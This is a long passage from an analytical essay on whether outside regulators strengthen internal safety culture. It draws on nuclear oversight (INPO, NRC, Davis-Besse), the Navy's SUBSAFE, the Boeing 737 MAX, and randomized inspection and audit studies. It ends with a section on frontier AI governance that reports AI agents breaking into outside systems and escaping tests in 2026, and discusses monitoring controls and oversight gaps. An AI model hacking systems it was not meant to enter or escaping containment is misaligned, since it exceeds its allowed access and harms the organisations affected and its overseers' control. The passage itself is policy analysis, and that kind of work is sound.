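Companies put up with this because an accident at one plant could close all the others, which is what Rees meant by "hostages of each other". They also have a financial reason, since the utilities' mutual insurer charges lower premiums for plants with good grades, and a company that left INPO might lose its insurance. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) states that INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

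### The regulator behind the peer pressure

INPO has no legal authority over the utilities, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) noted. According to Wallace's slides for a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and it became stronger only after senior executives reviewed it. Rees thought its peer pressure worked partly because the NRC stood behind it. Events at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, show why the NRC's backing mattered.

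In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at a nuclear plant owned by Philadelphia Electric, including operators asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors, met with the company, and wrote increasingly worried letters, but after more than two years the plant still wasn't fixed. In 1987 the NRC, prompted by INPO's concerns, ordered it to shut down. Philadelphia Electric proposed a restart plan, which a panel convened by INPO condemned. Several top executives lost their jobs.

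Both bodies were probably necessary here, since neither had managed alone. INPO had the better information but couldn't close the plant. The NRC could, but it relied on what INPO had found. INPO's private pressure probably became more effective because the NRC had used its public power once. After 1988, a utility that received a letter expressing concern from INPO had reason to think about what the NRC might do next.

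The commission gave electric utilities' handling of coal ash as an example of a similar industry policing itself without a regulator. When political opposition blocked federal rules on the toxic ash from coal-fired power stations, the utilities adopted a voluntary plan for managing it, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also ran nuclear plants and was a member of INPO. As with Merrell in Canada and the United States, one organisation behaved differently under different rules. But coal ash frightens people much less than a reactor does, and different staff managed it, so the NRC doesn't explain all of the contrast.

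### What improved

INPO's own figures show a large improvement. In the early 1980s, the typical American plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced by running at full power all year, and it had about six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the industrial accident rate had each fallen by a factor of seven.

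These numbers fit the third view but can't establish it. Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the utilities replaced troublesome equipment and gained decades of experience. Fewer automatic shutdowns make a plant safer, because each shutdown makes it depend on its backup systems. Producing more electricity mainly benefits the business, but the two gains largely went together, which must have made it easier for executives to accept INPO's advice. The third view would face a harder test in an industry where the safer choice usually loses money.

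An INPO would also be harder to run in an exploratory field. American reactors sit at fixed sites and use a small number of well-understood designs, so inspectors can compare a plant with the best of its peers. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, told the Deepwater Horizon commission that oil companies were moving into new places with new technology, and he seemed to doubt that all of INPO's methods would carry over. James Ellis, a retired admiral who led INPO until 2012, was also sceptical about copying it. The full title of his Stanford talk, *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, includes the question of why it can't be replicated, and his slides describe the nuclear industry's self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient".

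### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water inside. According to Lochbaum (2017), a nuclear engineer and longtime critic of the industry, if the lining had burst, the loss of cooling water could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island. He blamed managers who had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor.

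Both outside bodies, the NRC and INPO, had missed it. In autumn 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February. INPO had inspected the plant regularly. Lochbaum (2008) argued that INPO's failure was the more basic one. INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, so a plant that falls below the NRC's rules must already have fallen below INPO's, and the NRC would never find a badly run plant if INPO's pressure always worked.

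Davis-Besse matters to the third view mainly because the internal failure contributed to the regulatory one. Inspectors can't look at everything, so they rely on the plant's own records, and at Davis-Besse those records were misleading. In 2006 the operator agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had deceived the NRC about past inspections. If outside checks depend on the quality of internal information, the two layers are least likely to catch a problem at the plants with the worst cultures, which need them most.

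After the discovery, INPO made every American plant discuss the case and assess its own respect for safety. In 2003 it began special visits to look for boric acid corrosion, and by 2005 it had added principles of safety culture to its inspection criteria. The NRC could repair a plant's culture too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) found that the agency's interventions had restored a healthy safety culture at several plants, including some where workers had told NRC inspectors that they were reluctant to raise problems with their managers. This is useful evidence because the group usually criticizes the NRC. In the same report, the group argued that the NRC's own culture might be worse than the culture at those plants.

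### SUBSAFE

The US Navy built a version of this arrangement inside a single command. After *Thresher* sank in 1963, investigators suspected that the flooding had started at a failed pipe joint. The shipyard had tested 145 of the submarine's brazed joints with ultrasound and found about 14% substandard, but it had not tested the rest. Within months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme to ensure that a submarine's hull and the pipes open to the sea keep water out, and that the crew can get back to the surface if either leaks.

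SUBSAFE relies on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence. A shipyard must have records showing, for example, that it used the right alloy in a valve and that somebody tested the weld. Without those records, the Navy won't count the part as safe, however good it may be.

The programme also divides power. The manager responsible for delivering the submarine on time can't approve an exception to a safety requirement. Only engineers with technical authority, the power to set safety requirements and refuse exceptions, can do that. They aren't responsible for schedule or cost. A third office checks that the finished work matches what the engineers approved. NASA's study of the Navy lists the engineers and the submarine safety office as separate parts of the Naval Sea Systems Command, whereas Naval Reactors, in the same command, both sets requirements and checks compliance. SUBSAFE's principles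 include relying on written procedures rather than personalities, so it should depend less on finding another leader like Rickover.

By the Navy's usual count, it lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat from 1915 to 1963. Since then it has lost one, *Scorpion*, in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. This comparison is weaker evidence for SUBSAFE than it appears, because most of the 16 were primitive boats that sank before or during the Second World War. Only three sank between the end of the war and the start of SUBSAFE. Two of those three were lost to accidents that SUBSAFE was not designed to prevent, a battery explosion that sank *Cochino* in 1949 and a collision that sank *Stickleback* in 1958.

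That leaves the loss of *Thresher*. If the danger of flooding had stayed the same for the 81 years since the war and had sunk one submarine, the chance of that happening in the first 18 years, before SUBSAFE, would be about 22%. The record is good, but the programme's design is a better reason for confidence in it than the count of losses.

In August 2003, the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* cited two Navy programmes, SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors, as models for NASA. It recommended an independent engineering authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver to them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. This arrangement is closer to SUBSAFE than to Naval Reactors, whose director has to deliver a working ship.

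SUBSAFE partly supports the third view. Its offices check each other, and an engineer's refusal has force because someone else will find out if the shipyard ignores it. But the offices all answer to the same admiral, and no outside body licenses the submarines. The outside pressure came mainly from the loss of *Thresher* and the inquiries that followed, and the Navy itself has had to keep the memory alive.

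### Letting companies write the rules

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite turned the third view into a design for regulators, called enforced self-regulation. Each company writes its own safety rules, and a regulator approves them or sends them back. The company's compliance staff enforce the rules, and the regulator mostly checks that these staff are doing their job. Breaking the company's rules becomes an offence, and the head of compliance has to tell the regulator if managers overrule them.

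In Ayres and Braithwaite's approach, the regulator starts with persuasion when something goes wrong, then moves to warnings and fines, and can finally take away the company's licence. They thought the most severe penalties would make persuasion more effective, as the NRC's order to close Peach Bottom seems to have done for INPO. This approach should suit an exploratory field quite well, because the people doing the work usually know more about it than any official and can rewrite their own rules faster than a government can.

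INPO is a looser arrangement, because the utilities write its standards together and a plant that falls below them hasn't broken the law. Both arrangements need a regulator that is close enough to understand the work and independent enough to refuse it. American officials had struggled with that combination decades earlier.

In 1954, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992) describes the agency as publicising, subsidising and inspecting the industry at the same time. The conflict between these roles became visible in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build Fermi 1, the experimental reactor near Detroit that partly melted ten years later. The AEC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little information to be sure the reactor could run without danger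 to the public. The AEC issued a conditional construction permit anyway and refused to give Michigan a copy of the advisers' report. Nuclear News' *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023) explains that Congress responded by writing the committee into law and requiring it to publish its reports on licence applications.

In December 1960 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote to the AEC's chairman. Its letter, *Regulation and Safety of Nuclear Reactors* (1960), called for a separation between promotion and regulation "at the highest level practicable". The committee considered two separate agencies, but thought that two separate groups inside the AEC would do for the moment. It also wanted the safety staff to have direct access to the AEC's safety research and some influence over it. The committee wanted the safety staff to judge independently while staying in contact with the people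 who had the information.

Congress split the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC. Opinions differ on how much this was needed. A journalist who had covered the AEC wrote in Public Utilities Fortnightly that he saw no evidence of anything but scrupulous regulation. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a working paper, offers some support for the split. It found that reactors whose operating licences took 10% longer to review went on to have about 4% fewer reportable safety events, and it interprets this as a sign that separating regulation from promotion had worked. Longer reviews might also reflect later designs or more patient owners, although the result survived many statistical controls. Separation wasn't enough to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, four years after the NRC opened.

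### How delegation can hollow out the outside check

Boeing's 737 MAX is the most serious problem for the third view, because American aviation formally had everything it recommends. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could refuse to certify an airliner. It was short of specialists, so it authorised some of Boeing's engineers to check designs on its behalf. In principle, this gave safety staff standing within the company and gave the regulator good information. The Deepwater Horizon commission had mentioned aviation's designated engineers alongside INPO as an example of an industry policing itself.

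Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control program called MCAS reacted to a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. During development, Boeing had changed MCAS so that it could move the tail about four times as far as first planned. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know this when they agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had delegated much of the system's assessment to Boeing.

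Until about a decade earlier, the FAA had chosen the engineers who acted for it at Boeing, and they had reported to the FAA. Under a newer scheme, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing's managers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt potential undue pressure, according to the House committee that investigated the crashes. The engineers still formally had the FAA's authority, but their careers depended on a company that was racing to match a new Airbus.

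Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates, can happen this way without anyone bribing or threatening an official. An agency hands some of its work to a company for sensible reasons, and its specialists leave or lose practice until the agency can no longer tell whether the company is doing the work properly.

The NRC has faced the same accusation. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, complained that the agency had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 without requiring operators to do anything. Some of those issues may have turned out to be unimportant, so the number alone proves little. GAO found that the NRC did not routinely substitute INPO's inspections for its own, which is an important difference from the FAA's arrangement with Boeing. But about 12 times in two years, the NRC decided not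 to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. Utilities still got those warnings, but the public did not, because INPO's reports are confidential.

Supporters of the third view can reply that the MAX shows their mechanism working in reverse, because the engineers inside Boeing who were supposed to say no lost much of their power to do so as the FAA withdrew. That is a fair description, so the case doesn't refute the theory. But it does show that the theory is dangerous as advice, because a company that wants less supervision can always offer to build a stronger internal culture in exchange.

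### Mutual support or coexistence?

A regulator and a good culture can exist side by side without much effect on each other, so friendly relations between them don't show that each strengthens the other. The NRC's chair appeared at INPO's conference for chief executives in November 2025 (*Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, Nuclear News, 2026), and the two bodies together prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety. This could be a sign of mutual support or of a regulator that has grown too comfortable with the industry.

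The difference would appear if one of them changed. In the invented industry, internal checks stop 80 of 100 dangerous products and an outside body stops 18 of the other 20. Suppose budget cuts halve the share the outside body catches, from 90% to 45%.

| How the company responds to a weaker outside check | Internal checks stop | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| No change, because the two merely coexisted | 80 | 11 |
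| Internal checks weaken, because they depended on outside pressure | 60 | 22 |
| Internal checks improve, because staff had relied on the outside body | 90 | 5 or 6 |

Before the cuts, all three companies had the same record of two harms. Afterwards, an investigator would want to know whether workers reported fewer problems, whether managers overruled safety staff more often, and whether each company still paid for inspections that nobody outside demanded. If internal culture also affects how well outside inspection works, inspectors with the same budget and skill should start missing more faults at a plant where a new manager discourages reports.

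Peach Bottom and the plants where the NRC restored a healthy culture suggest that outside pressure can improve a company's habits. Davis-Besse suggests that bad habits can keep outsiders from seeing problems. These cases don't show how large either effect usually is, because people studied the plants after something had gone badly wrong. Randomised inspections can measure the effect of outside pressure more reliably.

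American nuclear power may soon provide another test. Geiger (2026), in *The transformation of the NRC*, judged that the agency's membership, mandate and relationship with the White House changed more in 2025 than in any comparable period in the previous four decades. In July 2025 the industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked for further changes in *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), including streamlining the NRC's offices for research, investigations and internal audit. The utilities still have INPO. If its peer pressure works without a strong regulator, a weaker NRC should make little difference to how the utilities run their plants. Trouble would probably appear first in INPO's grades, which the public can't see.

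## What causal studies show about inspections and culture

The historical cases are weak evidence about causes because the American and Soviet navies differed in money and politics as well as in how they treated reactors, and West Germany differed from the United States in more than its drug law. Researchers can get closer to cause and effect when chance decides which factories an inspector visits or which supervisors get coaching, because those chosen should otherwise be much like those not chosen. The best of these studies looked at ordinary workplaces, where people did familiar jobs with known hazards.

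### Inspections by lottery

Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones can make inspections look either less or more effective than they are. Inspectors tend to visit dangerous places, so inspected companies may have more injuries than others even if the visits help. But if inspectors arrive after an unusually bad year, injuries will probably fall the next year even if the inspection has no effect, because the bad year was partly bad luck. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), the usual statistical adjustments can still give highly inaccurate results.

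California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspection targets at random, which allows a fair comparison between inspected and uninspected workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. The inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers (Levine, 2012, testimony to a House committee). The researchers found no effect on sales, credit ratings, jobs, wages or the firms' survival.

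After inspections, total injury costs fell by a larger percentage than the number of injuries, so the average injury became almost a fifth cheaper. This suggests that companies weren't simply hiding minor injuries, which would have made the remaining injuries more serious and more expensive on average. The check is rough, because a few very expensive injuries can change the average a lot.

The inspected companies apparently had safety improvements available that cost too little to show up in their sales or employment, though a study of this size could have missed a small cost. Many hadn't made these improvements until an inspector came, which suggests that companies left to themselves don't always do everything worth doing for safety. It is less clear why the inspections worked. Managers may have feared a fine, or inspectors may have pointed out hazards that managers hadn't noticed and were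 glad to fix. If it was mostly the second, an outside adviser with no power to punish might have done nearly as well.

### Who pays the auditor

Gujarat, a state in western India, relied partly on private auditors to measure pollution from industrial plants. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the third-party audit system they studied was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid them from a central pool, and had other people recheck some of their readings. The auditors became more truthful,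 and the share of plants they falsely reported as within the limits fell sharply. The plants then reduced their pollution.

That last result matters most for the dispute over culture and regulation. The experiment made the information that reached the regulator more accurate, and this was apparently enough to make managers run cleaner plants, without new powers to punish or any attempt to change attitudes inside the plants. Boeing's arrangement with the FAA had moved in the opposite direction, from engineers chosen by the FAA to engineers chosen by Boeing.

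The experiment changed the auditors' pay, their assignment and the checks on their work together, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Companies are also unusually tempted to lie about pollution, since it mostly harms their neighbours. A company whose own staff or customers would be hurt has more reason to want honest results, though Merrell's thalidomide trials suggest that this isn't always enough.

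### Why twice as many inspections did so little

The same economists also ran an experiment on the regulator's own inspections (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the rate of inspection for one group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly more often.

In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in the group with extra visits were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for breaking the pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, those with emissions five times the standard. A regulator could therefore have made the experiment look like a success to politicians by reporting the citations and leaving out the pollution results.

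The extra visits did little partly because the regulator had already been choosing its targets fairly well. Duflo and colleagues found that half of the plants normally got less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Random visits mostly went to plants the regulator had some reason to leave alone. In the economists' simulations, inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on their model of how the plants and the regulator behave, so it is less certain than the experimental result. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

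The rest of the explanation is that the regulator largely reserved costly penalties for extreme polluters. Duflo and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the group with extra visits as it did elsewhere, because it was less likely to catch one of the worst offenders. A plant moderately over the limit could be inspected and cited, then carry on much as before.

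| Outside check | Who pays the checker | Who matches checkers with sites | What follows a bad finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California inspections | The state | A lottery | Orders to fix the hazard, and possibly a fine | 9% fewer injuries |
| Gujarat audits, usual system | The plant | The plant | The auditor seldom reports one | False reports |
| Gujarat audits, reformed | A central pool | A lottery | The regulator learns of it and may act | Less pollution |
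| Gujarat extra inspections | The state | A lottery | Usually little, except for extreme polluters | Slightly better compliance |

California also chose workplaces at random, and its inspections worked, so random targeting can't be the whole reason for the weak result in Gujarat. The penalty seems to be an important difference, but the studies differed in other ways too. The regulator in Gujarat was already visiting the worst plants, so the experiment measured the effect of additional visits, whereas the California study was closer to comparing a visit with none. Employers in California also paid for their workers' injuries through compensation insurance, which gave them another reason to fix what the inspector found.

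### Surveys before and after accidents

Studies of safety culture rarely use random assignment. Researchers usually give workers questionnaires and compare the answers with injury records. The questionnaires generally measure safety climate, which means employees' perceptions of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. A typical question is whether a worker's supervisor often checks that everyone is obeying the safety rules. Climate is easier to measure than culture, though people can give the answers they think management wants.

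The correlation between climate scores and injuries would be −1 if injuries fell in perfect step as climate scores rose, and 0 if the two were unrelated. Squaring it gives the share of the differences in injuries that goes along with differences in climate. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of −0.39 between the climate of a group or organisation and its accidents and injuries. That average doesn't separate surveys done before the injuries from surveys done after them.

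It matters whether a safety survey comes before or after an accident, because accidents also change people's opinions. A worker who has just watched a colleague lose a finger will probably think less of the company's commitment to safety, so a low score may be a result of the accident. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) collected 53 results, and in 42 of them the survey came after the injuries. Most of these results are therefore poor evidence that a good climate prevents injuries.

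For whole groups or organisations, the correlation between past injuries and later climate was −0.29, and between climate and later injuries it was −0.24. Beus and colleagues concluded that injuries predict climate better than climate predicts injuries. The evidence for that is limited, with only 10 results for one direction and 11 for the other, and margins of error that largely overlap. An earlier analysis by the psychologist Sharon Clarke also found the opposite order. It seems safer to say that the relationship runs in both directions.

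A correlation of −0.24 means that climate is associated with about 6% of the variation in later injuries. The true effect could be larger, because injuries at a single workplace are partly luck, which would keep the correlation low even if climate mattered a great deal. Beus and colleagues also cite a government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. If that fear is more common where the climate is poor, those workplaces will look safer than they are.

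However, even a survey taken before the injuries occur doesn't prove that a good climate prevents them, because a prosperous company may have both newer machines and happier workers. Climate also predicted injuries less well over longer periods, so surveys may be less useful for forecasting a disaster years away.

### A survey of American nuclear plants

Nuclear power is closer to the fields in dispute, and the NRC and INPO both keep detailed records. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used a survey that 2,876 people at 63 of the 65 US nuclear sites answered in summer 2010. Two of the researchers worked for the NRC and the third for INPO. They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

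Sites with higher scores had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns, with a correlation of −0.37 in the same year and −0.27 in the next. The overall score had statistically significant correlations with six of the measures in 2010 and seven in 2011, all in the direction that the culture view predicts. If culture and performance were unrelated, about one of the 22 correlations would be expected to be significant, so these results are unlikely to be due to chance. But only three measures had significant correlations in both years, and Morrow and colleagues wrote that their data don't permit conclusions about cause.

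The same-year results are especially hard to interpret. People answered the survey between June and August, and the 2010 counts include events from earlier that year, so staff may have rated their plant lower because it had just had a shutdown. The 2011 results avoid that problem, but a plant with old equipment could easily have both trouble and pessimistic staff two years in a row.

All 63 sites had the same regulator and the same peer body, so the presence of oversight can't explain why some performed better than others. This somewhat supports the culture view, although the study can't show how the plants would have behaved without the NRC.

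In the survey, the NRC also received more complaints from workers at plants where staff saw less of a "questioning attitude", meaning that people promptly identify and report problems. The correlation was −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. Morrow and colleagues suggested that workers who complain to the NRC may have lost confidence in the plant's own way of handling concerns. In Edmondson's hospitals, open departments reported more errors internally. The two findings fit together fairly well if people complain to a regulator mainly when complaining to their boss seems useless.

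### Coaching supervisors

The psychologist Dov Zohar has tested several times whether culture causes safety by changing how supervisors talk to their workers. In *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002), he gave supervisors weekly feedback, based on interviews with their workers, about how often they discussed safety. The supervisors' own managers saw the same figures and told the supervisors that safety was a high priority. In the 18 groups whose supervisors took part, the share of conversations that dealt with safety rose from 9% to 58% and minor injuries fell significantly, while neither changed in 18 comparison groups.

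In *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, Zohar and Luria (2003) extended the method to three companies and involved senior managers. One company was an oil refinery, where observers checked for practices such as the use of spark-free tools and proper electrical grounding. In its refining section, the share of supervisors' conversations that were about safety rose from about 35% to 50% during the three months of feedback, then to about 70% in the four months after the feedback ended. This suggests that managers had made the new habit part of the job.

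The most rigorous trial took place at a heavy manufacturing plant with 364 workers in 26 teams. In *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, Zohar and Polachek (2014) randomly chose 13 of the supervisors to receive feedback (one who was about to retire refused, and another took his place). Students phoned workers and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to the supervisor in their last conversation. Each supervisor chosen for feedback had two short meetings about the answers, six weeks apart. Two outside safety consultants, who didn't know which teams' supervisors had received feedback, inspected the shop floor before and after.

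| Measure | Coached teams, before and after | Other teams, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (out of 5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 |
| Consultants' safety score (out of 10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |
| Workload, as workers felt it (out of 5) | 2.75 → 2.37 | 2.73 → 2.64 |

The consultants' scores are the most convincing evidence. Workers could have answered the questionnaire more favorably simply because someone had asked their opinion, but it is harder to explain the drop in unprotected hazards on the shop floor that way. However, the trial did not count injuries, and the final measurements came only about two months after the coaching ended.

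Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, got similar results from a different programme with 520 health care employees in five organisations. Afterwards, participants scored higher on safety climate and safe behaviour than employees outside the programme. The hospital group that Raemon described took about eight years to cut its serious errors, so it is encouraging that climate can change within months, even if climate is easier to change.

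The supervisors in Zohar's trial also put less emphasis on speed after coaching. Workers at the manufacturing plant rated the importance of speed in their supervisor's last conversation at 2.27 out of 3 before the coaching and 1.41 afterwards. Management supported the project, which aimed to bring daily practice closer to the company's formal safety policy. The trials therefore show that a management that wants a better safety culture can get one quite cheaply. They don't show what makes a management want one, or whether it would keep going if a competitor were about to reach the market first. Gatekeepers are supposed to deal with managers who don't want a better safety culture or would give up on it under that pressure.

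### From common injuries to rare disasters

Researchers could detect a 9% fall in injuries with 818 workplaces because injuries are common. Suppose each workplace has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and inspections halve that chance (both figures are invented). The 409 uninspected workplaces would have a disaster about every two and a half years. Researchers would need about 45 disasters in that group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which would take roughly 110 years. Nobody will run such an experiment, so any claim about what prevents catastrophes has to rely partly on evidence about what prevents smaller harms.

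A smaller harm can stand in for a larger one only if the two share causes. In the nuclear survey, the overall culture score was related to unplanned shutdowns, but not significantly to worker injury rates in either year. If ordinary injuries and reactor problems have different causes, a plant could do well on one and badly on the other, as the Knolls laboratory did when it was very careful about radiation but not about asbestos. A programme that gets everyone to wear gloves might therefore not reduce the risk of a meltdown.

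In an exploratory field, nobody has a complete list of hazards. Gujarat's auditors measured known pollutants against a legal limit, and the consultants at Zohar's factory had a checklist. Such checks are probably less useful when the worst hazard isn't on the list. Some of the findings should carry over better. An auditor who depends on the company for the next contract has the same reason to play down a new hazard as an old one, and may find it easier because fewer people can tell that the report is wrong. Willingness to raise problems should also help with dangers nobody has written down, although none of these experiments tested that.

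These studies also leave the third view largely untested, because the California study counted injuries but didn't measure habits, and Zohar changed habits without changing what any outside body did. To test it, researchers could assign extra inspections at random and survey workers before and after about their willingness to report problems. A 2002 survey of the field for the NRC described the role of regulators in fostering strong safety cultures as unclear, and these experiments don't resolve the question.

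None of these studies randomised the power to forbid, either. The study of FDA deadlines comes closest, but it compared hurried reviews with unhurried ones, and every drug in it needed permission. The Gujarat inspections give some reason to expect a veto to work better than an inspection. An inspector's finding hurts a company only if officials punish it, which in Gujarat they rarely did unless a plant was extremely dirty. A company that needs permission loses money every month until officials grant it, so the penalty doesn't depend on how willing they are to punish. But officials need accurate information to use a veto well. If they had to rely on reports from auditors hired by the applicant, the Gujarat results suggest that many of those reports would show a figure just inside the limit.

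## How frontier AI developers behave without a licensing regulator

In the United States and the European Union, a company doesn't need government permission to train a frontier AI model, use it in-house or sell it. This makes frontier developers a good test of the culture view, since they also do exploratory work and are in a hurry. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests, and several developers then stopped some of their own work.

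Governments had some role, however. We need to know what outsiders could have made the companies do before we credit or blame culture for the companies' behavior.

### Who can stop a frontier developer?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the strongest powers. Its AI Office began enforcing the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), companies with the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, but they can continue without waiting for a reply.

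If a model turns out to be dangerous, the European Commission may ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to *Article 93*, a page of the Commission's online guide to the AI Act. These requests have some force because the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reported that when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents in September, a Commission spokesman mentioned recalls, but only for "extreme cases".

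The Commission's power to recall a model is closer to the FDA's power over a drug already on sale than to its power to refuse approval. Drug companies often failed to finish the studies they had promised to do after approval, and the Commission may have a similar problem with models already earning money. A recall would also apply only in the EU, so the company could keep training and using the model in California. But losing the European market would be expensive, so even the Commission's polite requests may have some influence.

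By early November the Commission had mainly asked questions. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that opening investigations was still possible, though press reports called the Commission's later dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic an investigation. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she sent both companies more questions on 6 November, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

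### The gap before release

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company before, or without, public release. OpenAI's staff, for example, had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did. A developer can also use a model internally to help build the next one, so a dangerous model could have large effects before anyone tries to sell it.

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, along with models that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that using a model inside the company usually counts as putting it into service. On that reading, the only models in internal use that would be exempt are those used purely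 for science, which excludes any that help to develop products. But Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also calls the matter an open question.

The Act's preamble gives some support to both sides. The text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights, but it states that models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced ones, should always be subject to the rules.

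After AI agents escaped from tests, lawyers told the press that the exemption for testing put these incidents outside the European Commission's reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

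If the official is right, the Commission gains its authority when the company's containment fails. American drug law had a similar gap before 1963, which let Merrell give unapproved thalidomide to doctors.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This is a loose version of the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, except that no official has to approve a company's rules first. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on disclosure rather than licensing.

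The federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four things:

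1. Controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and that stop them from hacking into systems they weren't meant to enter.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The promises cover training, so as written they apply to more of a company's internal work than the AI Act clearly does. But Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal requirements. It leaves open whether to turn the steps into law later, according to the text quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

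The external auditor is the most promising part, but there is no common auditor appointed by the government and no agreed testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The Gujarat experiments suggest that audits could be unreliable if each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did, because the auditor will have the same reason to report that everything is just inside the limit. The auditor's job is also narrower than a regulator's. The auditor checks whether the controls operate as intended, and they can do so while the remaining risk is still too high.

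| Outside check | Before or after release? | Can it forbid? | Does it reach internal deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
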